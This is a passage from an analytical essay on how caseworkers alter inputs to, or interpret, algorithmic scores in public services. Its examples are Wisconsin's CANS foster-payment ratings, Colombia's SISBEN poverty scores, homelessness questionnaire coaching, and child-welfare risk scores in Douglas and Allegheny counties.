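Others thought the basic rate was too low to give anyone a financial reason to foster. The state acknowledges in its own brochure that raising a child costs more than the basic rate provides. Exaggerating a child's mental health needs was a convenient way to make up the difference. But it would not help Level 1 foster parents, many of whom are relatives of the child, because they receive $384 a month and are not eligible for a supplement.

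Some of the pressure came from foster parents. Staff said most did their best for the children, but some took in several at once and ran foster care like a business. A supervisor said that a family who had received $1,500 for one child would treat that as their standard rate and demand it for the next, and that case managers were under pressure to score accordingly.

Staff also changed scores because there were too few places. The formula might recommend a residential care centre for a child with severe needs, but most centres had few openings. Staff then altered the scores, presumably downwards, and put the child in a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped to help. Everyone Saxena interviewed said that most placements depended on which good homes were available. Relatives could sometimes have helped, but the agency lost many of them because they couldn't afford the repairs that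 licensing required.

A caseworker could therefore need high ratings on a child's form to secure a payment and low ratings on the same form to justify a placement.

### How far the rule-and-standard claim holds

The state's documents complicate the first part of Saxena and Guha's claim, that Wisconsin meant CANS as a rule. The payment formula is certainly a rule. Once the ratings are entered, the software calculates the payment and the caseworker can't change the result.

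The level of need is closer to a presumption. Under the desk guide, it "does not prescribe a placement for a child but makes recommendations". Staff may put a child in a home below the child's level if they record an exception and explain what support the home will get. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Child And Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) Tool Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of a child at level 4 in a Level 2 home. Yet 80 percent of the people Saxena interviewed said they were mandated to use the placement that CANS recommended. The agency may have been stricter than the state, or staff may have taken a recommendation in official software as an order. The study doesn't show which.

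CANS ratings have always depended on professional judgment, because caseworkers rate each child against what is developmentally appropriate for the age. They must pass an annual certification exam to do this. If using CANS "as a standard" only means exercising judgment about the ratings, staff are doing what the state asks. The claim is interesting only if staff chose ratings to get a particular result because they thought the formula would otherwise defeat its own purpose. Schauer's account also suggests asking whether they would make the same choice in every similar case.

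The desk guide describes the 30-day window as arbitrary and lets staff override it in the child's interest to take account of earlier events. If a child has a crisis every year, a caseworker who bases the rating on last December's breakdown, and adds a note saying so, is probably following the guidance. These editions of the documents are probably later than the fieldwork, so staff at the time may have had less explicit permission.

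Raising scores to protect a placement partly fits the department's stated purpose for matching children with homes, which was to improve stability, safety and permanence. But the rating is supposed to describe the child, and here it describes how close the foster parents are to giving up. An agency can support a placement more openly by making an exceptional payment, outside the CANS formula, to keep a child in a foster home instead of a more restrictive setting. Under the department's *Foster Care Rate* (2021) software guide, staff enter that amount by hand with a stated reason. Saxena and Guha don't discuss whether staff at the agency used these payments or found them too hard to get, which would affect how we judge the changed scores.

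Raising scores to make up for a low basic rate is harder to describe as applying a standard. The legislature sets that rate, and the complaint that it is too low applies to every child, so it is not evidence of what a particular child needs. Staff who do this are correcting a policy they think is wrong, and they may well be right about the policy.

Matching the $1,500 a family received for its last child is bargaining. The payment depends on what the family received before and how hard they push, so two children with the same needs could bring in quite different amounts. When staff lower a score because the residential centre is full, they are coping with a shortage. No professional standard implies that a child needs less help because no bed is available. Staff are then fitting the assessment to the available placement, when they should choose the placement based on the assessment.

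One of the five practices fits the claim well, one fits it partly, and three are better explained by money, bargaining or scarcity. This tally doesn't show how often each practice occurred, and if most of the changes at the agency were like the yearly crisis, Saxena and Guha's description would be fair. An independent assessor could check this by rating a sample of the children again without knowing what their foster parents were paid. The programme director denied that staff were gaming anything and described the changes as interpreting policy.

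### Side effects

The payment can fall when a child gets better. If foster parents take a child to therapy and activities, the child's ratings and their supplement may both drop at the next six-monthly review. If Ben's three items all went down to 1, the payment to his foster mother, in a Level 2 home, would fall from $555 back to $495. One supervisor said that some excellent foster parents received half as much as others who put in no energy.

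State guidance partly addresses this by telling staff to lower a rating only if the improvement would last without the foster parents' extra effort. This protects foster parents whose work is still keeping a problem under control, but not those whose child really recovers. The caseworker also has to guess what would happen if the extra effort stopped. Whether it is unfair to reduce the payment after a real recovery depends on what the money is for. If the supplement covers the extra cost of a child's needs, it should fall when the needs do. The supervisor thought it should reward good care, which is a reasonable aim, but a formula that measures need can't achieve it.

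Saxena and Guha say the formula is set up to reward worsening behaviour. It does create that incentive, but they report foster parents exaggerating problems rather than letting them get worse.

Exaggerated ratings also affect children, because the ratings guide services as well as payments. Staff told the researchers that some children were going to individual therapy they didn't necessarily need. An underfunded system then pays both the foster parents and the therapist on the basis of the same inflated score.

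Altering scores also makes the records hard to trust. Policymakers had expected better care to reduce children's needs, and therefore costs, over time. The agency's data specialists described several cases in which the payment kept rising instead, and they blamed altered scores. But payments would also rise if a child's condition were getting worse, and once staff routinely alter ratings, nobody can tell the two causes apart from the data alone. The agency couldn't easily investigate because it had to record everything in the state's system and couldn't download its own cases for analysis.

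Inaccurate ratings also spread, because the state's software copies CANS information into the child's case plan, the plan for a permanent home and the information that goes to carers. A caseworker who exaggerates a rating for aggression to help one foster family might make the next family less willing to take the child. When staff lower scores to fit an available bed, they hide the shortage from the officials who could fund more places.

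CANS ratings depend on who does the rating, even when no one deliberately changes them. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to identify mental health needs. Therapists have medical training, but they are also paid to treat the needs they find, while caseworkers have to arrange appointments for the needs they find. Incentives can therefore lower ratings as well as raise them.

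### The agency's own tool

The agency also used a tool of its own, and staff liked it much better. Its name, 7ei, stands for "seven essential ingredients", and it comes from trauma-informed care, an approach that interprets a child's behaviour in the light of what the child has been through. The team discusses a case and scores it in seven areas:

- what the child has been exposed to;
- how it affects the child;
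- whether the carers understand the connection between trauma and behaviour;
- what sets off severe distress and how to respond;
- the child's relationships;
- the child's sense of identity and purpose;
- the carers' capacity and support.

Supervisors track changes in the scores over the life of a case. If the score for managing distress falls, the team has to consult a clinical supervisor and agree on what to do next. The scores don't determine payments, placements or services.

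Only one person on each team, a supervisor or consultant, learns the scoring criteria and runs the meeting, which leaves the others free to talk. A supervisor said that conversations tended to drift off topic and that 7ei helped bring them back. She might notice that a child's trouble with relationships stemmed from an early experience the team had discussed ten minutes before. This use is close to what Lyons intended for CANS.

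Saxena and Guha report that 7ei leads to better outcomes, but their evidence is thin, consisting of what they saw in meetings and what staff told them. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said that all decision-making started from 7ei, which shows that they used the tool but doesn't show that children did better. The study doesn't compare how often children moved, or how long they waited for a permanent home, with and without the tool. The agency's leaders did not allow publication of the complete tool, so outsiders can't examine its scoring.

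The agency introduced 7ei together with extensive training in trauma, specialist supervision that included a national expert, and regular meetings where experienced staff helped newer ones. Any of these might help children even without a scoring sheet. The interviewees worked for the organisation that had invested in the programme, and some were senior there, but they also described its limits. Prosecutors could still oppose a child's return because of a parent's past, whatever the team had concluded, and the programme director pointed out that the only new recruits available were recent graduates.

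Staff probably scored 7ei more honestly than CANS, because they had little to gain by changing the scores. But this may be more because no money depended on the scores than because 7ei was well designed. If Wisconsin used the seven scores to set payments, foster parents would have the same reason to press for higher ones and caseworkers the same reason to agree. Because 7ei doesn't set payments, it can't replace the part of CANS that causes most of the trouble, and the state would still need some way to decide how much to pay Ben's foster mother.

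## Changing what goes into the tool: gaming, repair work or interpretation

Whatever formula a state uses to pay Ben's foster mother, the software can't check whether he slept badly. It works from what his caseworker types, so she controls much of the result even where she can't change it directly.

Gaming, in the broadest sense, means choosing inputs to get a wanted output, whatever the motive. Many people use the word only as an accusation. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, for example, apply it to strategic behaviour that harms society and wins people something they should not have. On their definition, someone who uses her knowledge of a formula to escape an unjustified refusal is not gaming it. They had in mind the people a tool assesses, such as loan applicants, but the same question of what counts as gaming arises for the staff who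 fill it in.

### Why audits miss it

A caseworker who changes an entry, unlike one who overrides the tool's recommendation, leaves no record in the file that she departed from it. If 15 of 100 files contain a false entry, an auditor who recalculates every result will still find all 100 correct. To catch the 15, she would have to visit the families, which at two hours a visit would take 200 hours, compared with less than two hours for recalculating at a minute per file. Even then, a visit might come too late to show whether an entry was false, because a child who slept badly in March may be sleeping well by June.

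Jennifer Raso's *Displacement as Regulation* (2017) describes this kind of discretion in Ontario Works, a Canadian welfare programme. The programme had introduced new software to manage cases and work out what clients were due. Caseworkers learned to enter client data so that the software produced the decision they thought right. Managers and auditors couldn't see this because they received ordinary decisions that followed correctly from the data.

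Bovens and Zouridis expected software to move discretion from frontline staff to designers. In Ontario, caseworkers kept some of that discretion but used it when entering data rather than when making the decision. Raso's study is qualitative, so it is good evidence that caseworkers did this but can't show how many decisions it affected.

### A pile-up below the cut-off

Thousands of false entries can leave a pattern even when each one is hard to spot. In the 1990s Colombia introduced a poverty score, called SISBEN, to decide who should get help from social programmes. Interviewers went door to door with a questionnaire about housing, utilities, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but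 each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover studied what happened when local officials learned the eligibility formula. The 2010 version of their paper covers about 18 million people in urban areas, interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also handed out as a pamphlet. From 1998, there were many more people just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap widened in the following years.

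Statisticians call this pile-up bunching. A poverty score adds up many small facts about a family, so poverty alone should make the number of people change gradually from one score to the next, rather than drop sharply between 47 and 48.

Suppose a city interviews 20,000 people, the cut-off to qualify is a score of 47, and 1,000 people land on each score from 45 to 50. Then 3,000 people score 45 to 47, and another 3,000 score 48 to 50. If officials lower the scores of 1,200 people in the upper group just enough for them to qualify, the counts become 4,200 and 1,800, or 21 percent and 9 percent of the city's interviews. The difference is 12 percentage points. Camacho and Conover divided this kind of difference by the number of scores on each side, which here gives 4, and used the result to compare cheating across municipalities.

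Bunching just under the line can have innocent causes, but the evidence counted against two of them. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to alter the answers, showed smooth distributions. This suggests that the economy had not pushed more families just under the line, because the same jump should then have appeared in those surveys. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed about the same, which suggests that officials had not simply become better at finding poor people, since they would then have shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods.

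Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the original scores, and the distribution of recalculated scores jumped at 47 too. Most of the manipulation was therefore in the answers, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed it.

To find where the answers came from, they looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers, and identified about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews in different neighbourhoods on a single day, all handled by the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person, and everyone scored 31. These records would not add to the pile-up just below 47, so the size of the jump there can understate the amount of cheating.

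Some households probably cheated as well. There were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview. But lenient interviewers could not have produced 45,000 matching interviews in a day, and Camacho and Conover think that much of the manipulation was centralised and political. The jump was larger where the previous election for mayor had been closer. A mayor could not serve two terms in a row but could still help the party's next candidate. Before the formula became known, people thought that an interview was enough to get benefits, and many municipalities strategically scheduled unusually many interviews around elections, although every answer may have been true.

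SISBEN is therefore weak evidence about caseworkers who bend a form for a client they know, but it shows that a sharp cut-off, local control of the data and knowledge of the formula can together corrupt a tool on a large scale. Bunching can't identify which of the people scoring 46 belong there, or why somebody changed the others' scores. It also reveals manipulation only where there is a sharp cut-off. Wisconsin adds a fixed amount to the foster payment for each serious rating, so raised ratings would increase the totals without clustering at any particular payment.

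Cofone and Strandburg advise against accepting fear of gaming at face value as a reason to keep formulas secret, because officials can also use it to hide their own bad decisions. They recommend asking who would receive the information and what those people could do with it. In Colombia, the formula went to the people who controlled the records, so the case may not justify secrecy elsewhere. The jump also seems to have been smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers to keep an eye on officials, although that evidence is only suggestive.

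Keeping the rules secret doesn't remove discretion from data entry. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an article about Polish job centres, describes software that sorted unemployed people into profiles by rules that the government kept secret. The software was supposed to standardise the decisions of frontline staff, but they still needed a great deal of discretion to use it. Colombia's government later changed the formula and began checking what people reported against 34 public and private databases, according to the Colombian digital rights organisation Fundación Karisma.

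### Coaching people in a housing queue

American homelessness services have often rationed housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). It asks about a person's health, risks and history of homelessness, and gives a score from 0 to 17. A single adult who scores 9 or more is supposed to be considered for permanent housing with support. The answers come mostly from the person being assessed, according to the Homeless Hub (2018), a Canadian research library, although the original version also had four items for the interviewer to rate. Staff who want to change a score therefore usually have to influence what the client says.

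Brown, Fyall and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, studied this in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They spoke to 18 tenants, 27 frontline staff and 11 policy leaders in 2019. Both tenants and staff said that some interviewers coached people towards a high score. One tenant learned in advance that a score of 16 or 17 would give a good chance of housing, and admitted to answering with that in mind. Those scores are far above 9, presumably because the county had so few homes to offer.

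Some interviewers repeated the questionnaire until a client reached a priority score. This can work even if no answer is false. Suppose a client's answers vary with his mood and the interviewer, so that he is equally likely to score 7, 8, 9 or 10 each time. One interview gives him a 50 percent chance of reaching the priority score of 9. If staff interview him three times and keep the best score, his chance rises to 87.5 percent.

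Coaching may also make a score more accurate, because many people understate their problems. Some interviewers had to ask about drug use in shelters that required residents to be sober. Undocumented immigrants feared deportation, and staff thought Black clients had good reasons not to confide in a white stranger. An interviewer who explains that admitting to drug use will count in a client's favour is helping him to tell the truth. The same explanation might lead the next client to invent a drug habit, and the interviewer may not know which has happened.

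It isn't clear how accurate the scores are even without gaming. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool* examined records of 1,495 people who answered the questionnaire between 2014 and 2016, and found that total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. The Markup (2023), in *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People Experiencing Homelessness Lower Priority Scores*, analysed more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area and found that White people received scores in the neediest category more often than Black people. If the tool underrates Black clients' needs, a caseworker who coaches them could be correcting an error.

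But clients in a housing queue compete for the same flats. If the county has ten flats and coaching moves a client from twelfth place to tenth, someone else loses a flat. That person may be in greater need and have a caseworker who follows the instructions, or no caseworker at all. One policy leader in King County suspected that the people who had not learned to game the questionnaire were the ones who most needed housing. Brown and colleagues found no system for giving everyone the same chance of a second interview, and concluded that this kind of advocacy undermined the county's aim of treating people equally. In Los Angeles, a woman who scored too low for housing asked her case manager why, and he didn't know, so he probably couldn't have coached her.

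The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022), an American advocacy organisation, considered the questionnaire imperfect but a step towards evaluating everyone in the same way. Caseworkers had previously often had complete discretion over who got housing. Coaching brings back some of that discretion and makes it harder to see, because the outcome appears as a score. King County stopped relying on the questionnaire in October 2020 and had removed it entirely by March 2022.

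### Who gains from a changed entry

For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed people building prediction models for governments. They point out that gaming inside agencies has received much less attention than gaming by the public in discussions of algorithmic decisions, even though researchers on public administration have long documented it. For example, a tax official told them that auditors whose pay depends on the fraud they find might discover a first case and then wait for more to accumulate before acting.

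The practices described so far benefit quite different people.

| Who gains | What staff do | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Coach a homeless person towards a higher score | The next person in the queue |
| The worker | Rate a need low, which avoids having to arrange treatment | The child who needed it |
| The agency | Lower a child's ratings to fit the only free bed | The child, and officials who plan future places |
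| A paid third party | Raise ratings because foster parents demand their usual rate | The state, and children whose foster parents don't bargain |
| A politician | Lower poverty scores to win votes | Poorer families who share the budget |

Incentives can also affect ratings without anyone intending it. Saxena and Guha point out that therapists may find more needs than caseworkers on Wisconsin's CANS form because of how therapists are paid or trained. To find out which, researchers could ask therapists to rate children they will never treat. If the ratings stayed high, training would be the more likely cause.

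The table suggests which claims to doubt. When staff say they changed an entry for the child's sake, for example, readers can ask whether the change also saved them work. The table doesn't separate good practices from bad ones, because a caseworker who helps her own client may harm a stranger, and one who refuses to inflate a rating may be protecting her agency's budget.

### Is all policy gamed?

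The programme director of the Wisconsin agency rejected the charge of gaming. She told Saxena and Guha that government policy is contradictory and that staff like hers exist to fill the gaps. In her view, CANS is a policy, so they interpret it as they would any other. If they were gaming CANS, she said, "that would mean we are gaming all policy."

She is right about many entries. Two caseworkers can agree that Ben wakes three or four times a night and still disagree about whether to rate his sleep 1 or 2. Whoever chooses 2 has decided what "needs action" means, and somebody has to decide that before anyone can use the form.

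Suppose that Ben has never shown any interest in fire, and his caseworker rates him 1 for fire setting to raise his level of need. However she understands the form, she has reported something about Ben that she believes is false. Interpreting a policy means working out what it requires in a given case, whereas a false entry misreports the facts of the case. Somebody can therefore object to false entries without objecting to everything that officials do with policies, so the director's conclusion doesn't follow. The director's own description, that staff interpret CANS and "bend it however necessary," seems to cover both interpretation and false entries.

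She could have given a better reply, which is that entries on a form mean whatever the people who use the form understand by them. If everyone at the agency knows that a high rating often means "this foster family needs more support", the rating deceives nobody there, just as nobody mistakes an asking price for a valuation. But the ratings also reach the child's next foster parents and the state's analysts, who may not know about this convention.

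Some cases fall between the two. A caseworker might schedule Ben's assessment just after a bad week, or a homelessness worker might repeat an interview, and each recorded answer would be true. In these cases it helps to ask whether staff would defend the entry openly. A caseworker who rates Ben's sleep at 2 can write "wakes three or four times a night, foster mother has given up a shift" in the notes, and a supervisor can agree or disagree. It is harder to imagine a worker writing "interviewed four times, best score entered". Some of the Wisconsin caseworkers hid what they were doing, which people who are confident in their interpretation of a policy don't usually need to do.

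Secrecy isn't always the caseworker's fault, however. The Colorado eligibility workers who entered fictitious data to get around incorrect rules in their software were arguably right to do so. The case for a false entry is strongest where the law clearly requires the result and there is no honest way to reach it. It is weaker in Wisconsin if staff could get exceptional payments instead.

An interpretation should also apply to all similar cases. If three wakings a night justify a rating of 2 for Ben, they justify a 2 for a child whose foster parents never complain. A caseworker who raises ratings only for families who press her, or only for those she likes, isn't interpreting the form. Even a sensible reading can produce unequal treatment if it spreads by word of mouth, because the clients of experienced staff benefit first. A supervisor could fix this by writing the reading down for everyone,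 but the state might then see it and disapprove.

### What later models learn

A changed rating can still matter after the child has moved on, because agencies increasingly use old records to build new tools. According to Saxena and Guha, developers now train prediction models on past child welfare assessments, and Wisconsin uses an algorithm to estimate the risk that a family will return to the system. They don't say whether that algorithm uses CANS ratings.

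Suppose 200 children have a serious rating for aggression, and staff exaggerated half of those ratings to raise payments. Within a year, 40 of the 100 children with accurate ratings lose their foster home, as do 10 of the 100 with exaggerated ratings. A model trained on these records will associate a serious rating with a 25 percent risk of losing a foster home, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

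The error could also go the other way. If staff exaggerate mainly when foster parents are about to give up, a high rating will predict a lost home quite well, but it will reflect the caseworker's worry rather than aggression. That might be useful until the state changed its payment formula. Staff would then stop exaggerating, and the predictions would get worse without anyone knowing why.

Honest work can distort data too. Veale and colleagues report that one police department received a tip about human trafficking at car washes and began to investigate them. Its model then predicted trafficking at car washes and nowhere else. WARM, a child welfare risk assessment, relies heavily on how cooperative parents are and how stressed they seem, and caseworkers score both without asking the parents. Saxena and Guha argue that such scores partly record how a family reacted to being investigated. Keeping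 deliberate falsehoods out of the records would therefore remove a source of error that analysts have little chance of finding later, but it would not remove these other distortions.

### Repair work and its critics

Saxena and Guha use the word "gamification" for what the Wisconsin caseworkers did, but they think "repair work" describes it better. They borrow the idea of repair from research on how people keep technology going when it breaks down. In an agency, it means the unrecognised labour staff put into making a badly fitting system work for the people it serves. The Wisconsin caseworkers had to collect the data and also spend time making the formula's results tolerable, and they remained answerable if a decision went badly.

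Calling these changes "repair work" directs attention to the people who designed the system, whereas "gaming" makes a fault in the formula look like a fault in the staff. It also explains why a tool may look better than it is. Suppose a formula gives a bad result in 15 of every 100 cases and caseworkers quietly fix 12 of them by changing the inputs. Managers will see three bad results and conclude that the formula works. They may then cut the staff time that made it work, or recommend it to another agency whose caseworkers haven't learned the fixes. But this is also an argument against quiet repair, since the 12 corrected cases leave no evidence that the formula needs changing.

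A more basic objection is that people can't agree on what counts as repair until they agree on what is broken. Lipsky's Boston housing clerks could have called their coaching of favoured applicants repair work, but the applicants they failed to coach would have called it discrimination. Brown and colleagues raise a similar concern about King County, where staff acted out of sympathy for clients but gave some a better chance than others. The judgment that the Wisconsin changes made the system work for clients also comes mostly from the people who made or supervised those changes.

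Repair seems the right word for what the Colorado workers did, since a statute independently showed that the software was wrong. In Wisconsin, the word fits when workers raised a rating ahead of a child's yearly crisis, but not when they raised one to match what a foster family received for its last child.

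## How caseworkers read a score

A Wisconsin caseworker can raise a foster payment because she supplies the ratings. When a computer calculates a risk score from years of government records, a caseworker enters much less information. Her remaining discretion is mostly in how she interprets the score, and agencies often give her no instruction beyond taking it into account.

Several American counties now use such scores at their child protection hotlines. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, staff either screen the report in, sending it for investigation, or screen it out, closing it without one. Researchers rarely get to watch these decisions, but *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of the meetings where caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, made them.

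### Douglas County's score

The Douglas County Decision Aide uses 460 predictors, drawn from child welfare and public benefits records, to give each child a score from 1 to 20. The score ranks children by the predicted chance that the authorities will remove them from home within 24 months. At the time of the study, a score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5 percent, and a score of 20 meant a chance of 35 percent. If the prediction is right, about 65 of every 100 children with the highest score would not be removed within those 24 months.

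The county developed the tool with the Auckland University of Technology, using records from the rest of the Denver area. The model had no data on parents' criminal records or the new report. A child with a fresh injury and no history could therefore get a very low score.

A team of caseworkers first looked up the family's past contact with child protection and the courts. They then read the new report and discussed whether to investigate. They opened the score only after that discussion, and were supposed to factor it into their final decision. A referral took about 12 minutes on average, including three minutes on the family's history and four and a half on the report. In a three-hour training session, staff had learned that the score came from historical data, left out the current report and did not require any particular action.

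Opening the score last keeps it from swaying the team's judgment too early. It also means that caseworkers have usually made up their minds, and may have defended their view to colleagues, before they see it.

The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, as part of a larger trial. It filmed 52 meetings. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could see the score.

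### Agreement, indifference and surprise

When the score matched the team's view, staff accepted it and moved on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone criticise a score that agreed with the team, although those scores had the same gaps as the others. Every score leaves out the current report, so a team that distrusts a 19 for that reason should not be reassured by a 2.

Staff ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team, unsure about a complex referral, opened the score and found an 8, which seemed inconclusive to them. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number." The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for each score, but staff discussed only the score. An 8 looks like the middle of a 20-point scale, but it meant a predicted chance of removal below 5 percent.

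Nobody in the transcripts set a threshold, such as a predicted rate of 10 percent, above which a score would be a reason to investigate. With a threshold, every score would have counted for or against investigating. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff may have overlooked the rates or found the differences in the middle of the scale too small to be meaningful. Choosing a threshold is also a policy decision, and the training did not set one.

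Staff paid most attention to scores that surprised them, but they generally looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering the referral. Some thought the tool relied too much on the past. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and the concerns about a parent's substance use were old, and the agency had already investigated them. Another team used the same objection to argue for investigating a child's injury, guessing that the score would have been a 1 if the family had no history.

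Others suspected that the tool gave too much weight to certain facts, especially alcohol use. When a report mentioned that the parents had been sober for two weeks, staff attributed the high score to the parents' earlier drinking. They couldn't check this because the screen did not show which predictors had raised the score.

Staff also argued that the tool lacked context. They knew who had made a report and whether that person was going through a divorce, and they often knew which adults the child lived with. They justified four closures by noting that the family was already in contact with a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In a neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker said she wasn't hearing that the boy was malnourished. She added that he had soap, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually made it home from school.

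Staff were right that the tool left out the current report, but some expected high scores because of parents' criminal records, which the model didn't use. The argument about the soap may be a good reason to think that the new report was minor, but it can't show that the score of 19 was too high, because the score didn't take that report into account.

### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between a child's score and how likely teams were to investigate (coefficient -0.02 per point on the scale, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They took this as confirmation that scores rarely led staff to reconsider.

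The result is weaker evidence for that than it may look. The standard error is large enough that a ten-point rise in the score could go with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher. The test also can't show whether caseworkers followed the score or simply agreed with it. If they and the model had relied on the same facts, high scores would have gone with investigations even if nobody had opened the tool. The lack of association is consistent with staff mainly judging the new report while the score reflected the past. The transcripts are better evidence of influence because they record what staff did after seeing the score.

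In the transcripts, a high score changed only two decisions. One team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take seriously that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. Another team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. In both cases the score gave caseworkers a reason to act on a doubt, though it added no facts about the allegation. Both teams moved towards investigation, and the study reports no team that dropped an investigation because of a low score.

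Eiermann and colleagues point out that their data come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. Staff knew that researchers were recording them, but not what questions they would ask. The transcripts contain no sign that staff saw the tool as a threat to their authority, but staff might have used it differently if they had had more experience with it or if supervisors had challenged them more often. The habit of explaining scores away may partly account for the modest effects in the larger trial.

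### Allegheny County's score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score for much longer. Call screeners began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and a second version followed in December 2018. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the tool as in current use. The Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities, and no outcome seems to have become public. In an article accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and co-authors find that the tool narrowed racial gaps in screening.

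State law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score. Staff have discretion over reports of neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, which made up about 82 percent of the total after the county introduced the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

One Allegheny County web page says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while another says that it predicts placement in foster care. These differ because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and the authorities can remove a child who was in less danger than they thought. One call screener also noticed that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove children.

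A call screener takes the call, gathers records, runs the tool and recommends what to do, and a supervisor then decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who wants to close the report must go through an override process and record the reasons. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) calls these scores mandatory screen-ins, while *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes guidelines that "strongly encourage" investigation. Because supervisors can override it with reasons, the rule is formally a presumption in favor of investigation.

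### Guessing at the formula

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the county introduced the tool. The county published detailed documentation of the tool but deliberately told its staff little about it, fearing they would manipulate the inputs.

Staff tried to work out the formula. They guessed scores before running the tool, much as the Douglas County teams did. Sometimes they ran it without a relative, ran it again with the relative included, and compared the results.

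Many of the caseworkers' theories about the score were right, including that repeated reports and younger children raised it. They also thought that more people on a report meant a higher score, but only more parents raised it, while more children lowered it. One call screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then added new allegations to an old case and watched the score rise. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

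Staff used these theories to decide whether a score was too high. A call screener who thinks that repeated calls from a feuding parent produced a score of 17 will discount it, and may ignore a real warning if she is wrong. Secrecy also didn't clearly prevent manipulation. One worker who believed that the type of allegation counted was reluctant to enter too many allegations in case they drove the score up unfairly.

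### What the call screeners knew

Call screeners had often just spoken to somebody who knew the family. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, and staff sent the report for investigation.

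In both examples staff corrected a clear gap in the tool's information. Another decision is harder to judge. A call screener dismissed a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years. She may well have been right, but a model can also give old offences less weight, and a caseworker who doesn't know whether it does may discount them a second time.

Many staff also thought the score measured the wrong thing. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the score was a two-year forecast. All four supervisors and several call screeners still said they consulted it when unsure, and one thought it could correct a tendency to be too harsh or too lenient about a dirty house. But staff generally disregarded scores of about 10 to 14, as the Douglas County teams did, so the tool helped with uncertain cases mainly when the score was high or low.

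Staff may not accurately report how they use a score. One call screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score that was still below 18.

### Ignoring, deferring and combining

The main evidence on staff in other agencies is what they report about their own work. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, also carried out seven observations at two counties. Teams there compared the tool's prediction with the report and the family's history, then made a decision that could differ from the prediction.

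Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services staff in Britain and the United States about three tools, one of which simply raised flags when a child met set criteria. Nine combined the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it and one deferred to it (two people fell into two groups).

Snow found five conditions that separated those who combined from those who ignored:

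- They understood what data the tool used and roughly how it worked.
- They accepted that human judgment has limits and biases.
- They saw some value in the tool for their own work.
- They had a chance to suggest changes to it.
- The tool usually confirmed what they expected.

Snow regards the last condition as a poor reason to trust a tool, because it rewards agreement instead of accuracy. The others sound sensible, but they might result from using a tool as much as lead to it. Someone who consults a score every day will probably learn more about it and find more uses for it. Training doesn't explain the difference, since people with the same training understood the same tool very differently. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool in daily work, so their answers were predictions about themselves.

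The definition of "combining" was also broad enough to include any interviewee who was willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, and many of the Douglas County caseworkers would probably have said they were willing to do so.

Combining a tool with judgment doesn't remove bias. Snow gave interviewees a case that the tool rated low-risk and told them that staff had wrongly closed a nearly identical case the week before. Several said they would now be more cautious. Snow treats this as a bias towards vivid memories, though a recent mistake can also be a fair reason to trust a tool less. By Snow's count, seven of the nine interviewees who combined the tool with their own judgment showed signs of bias.

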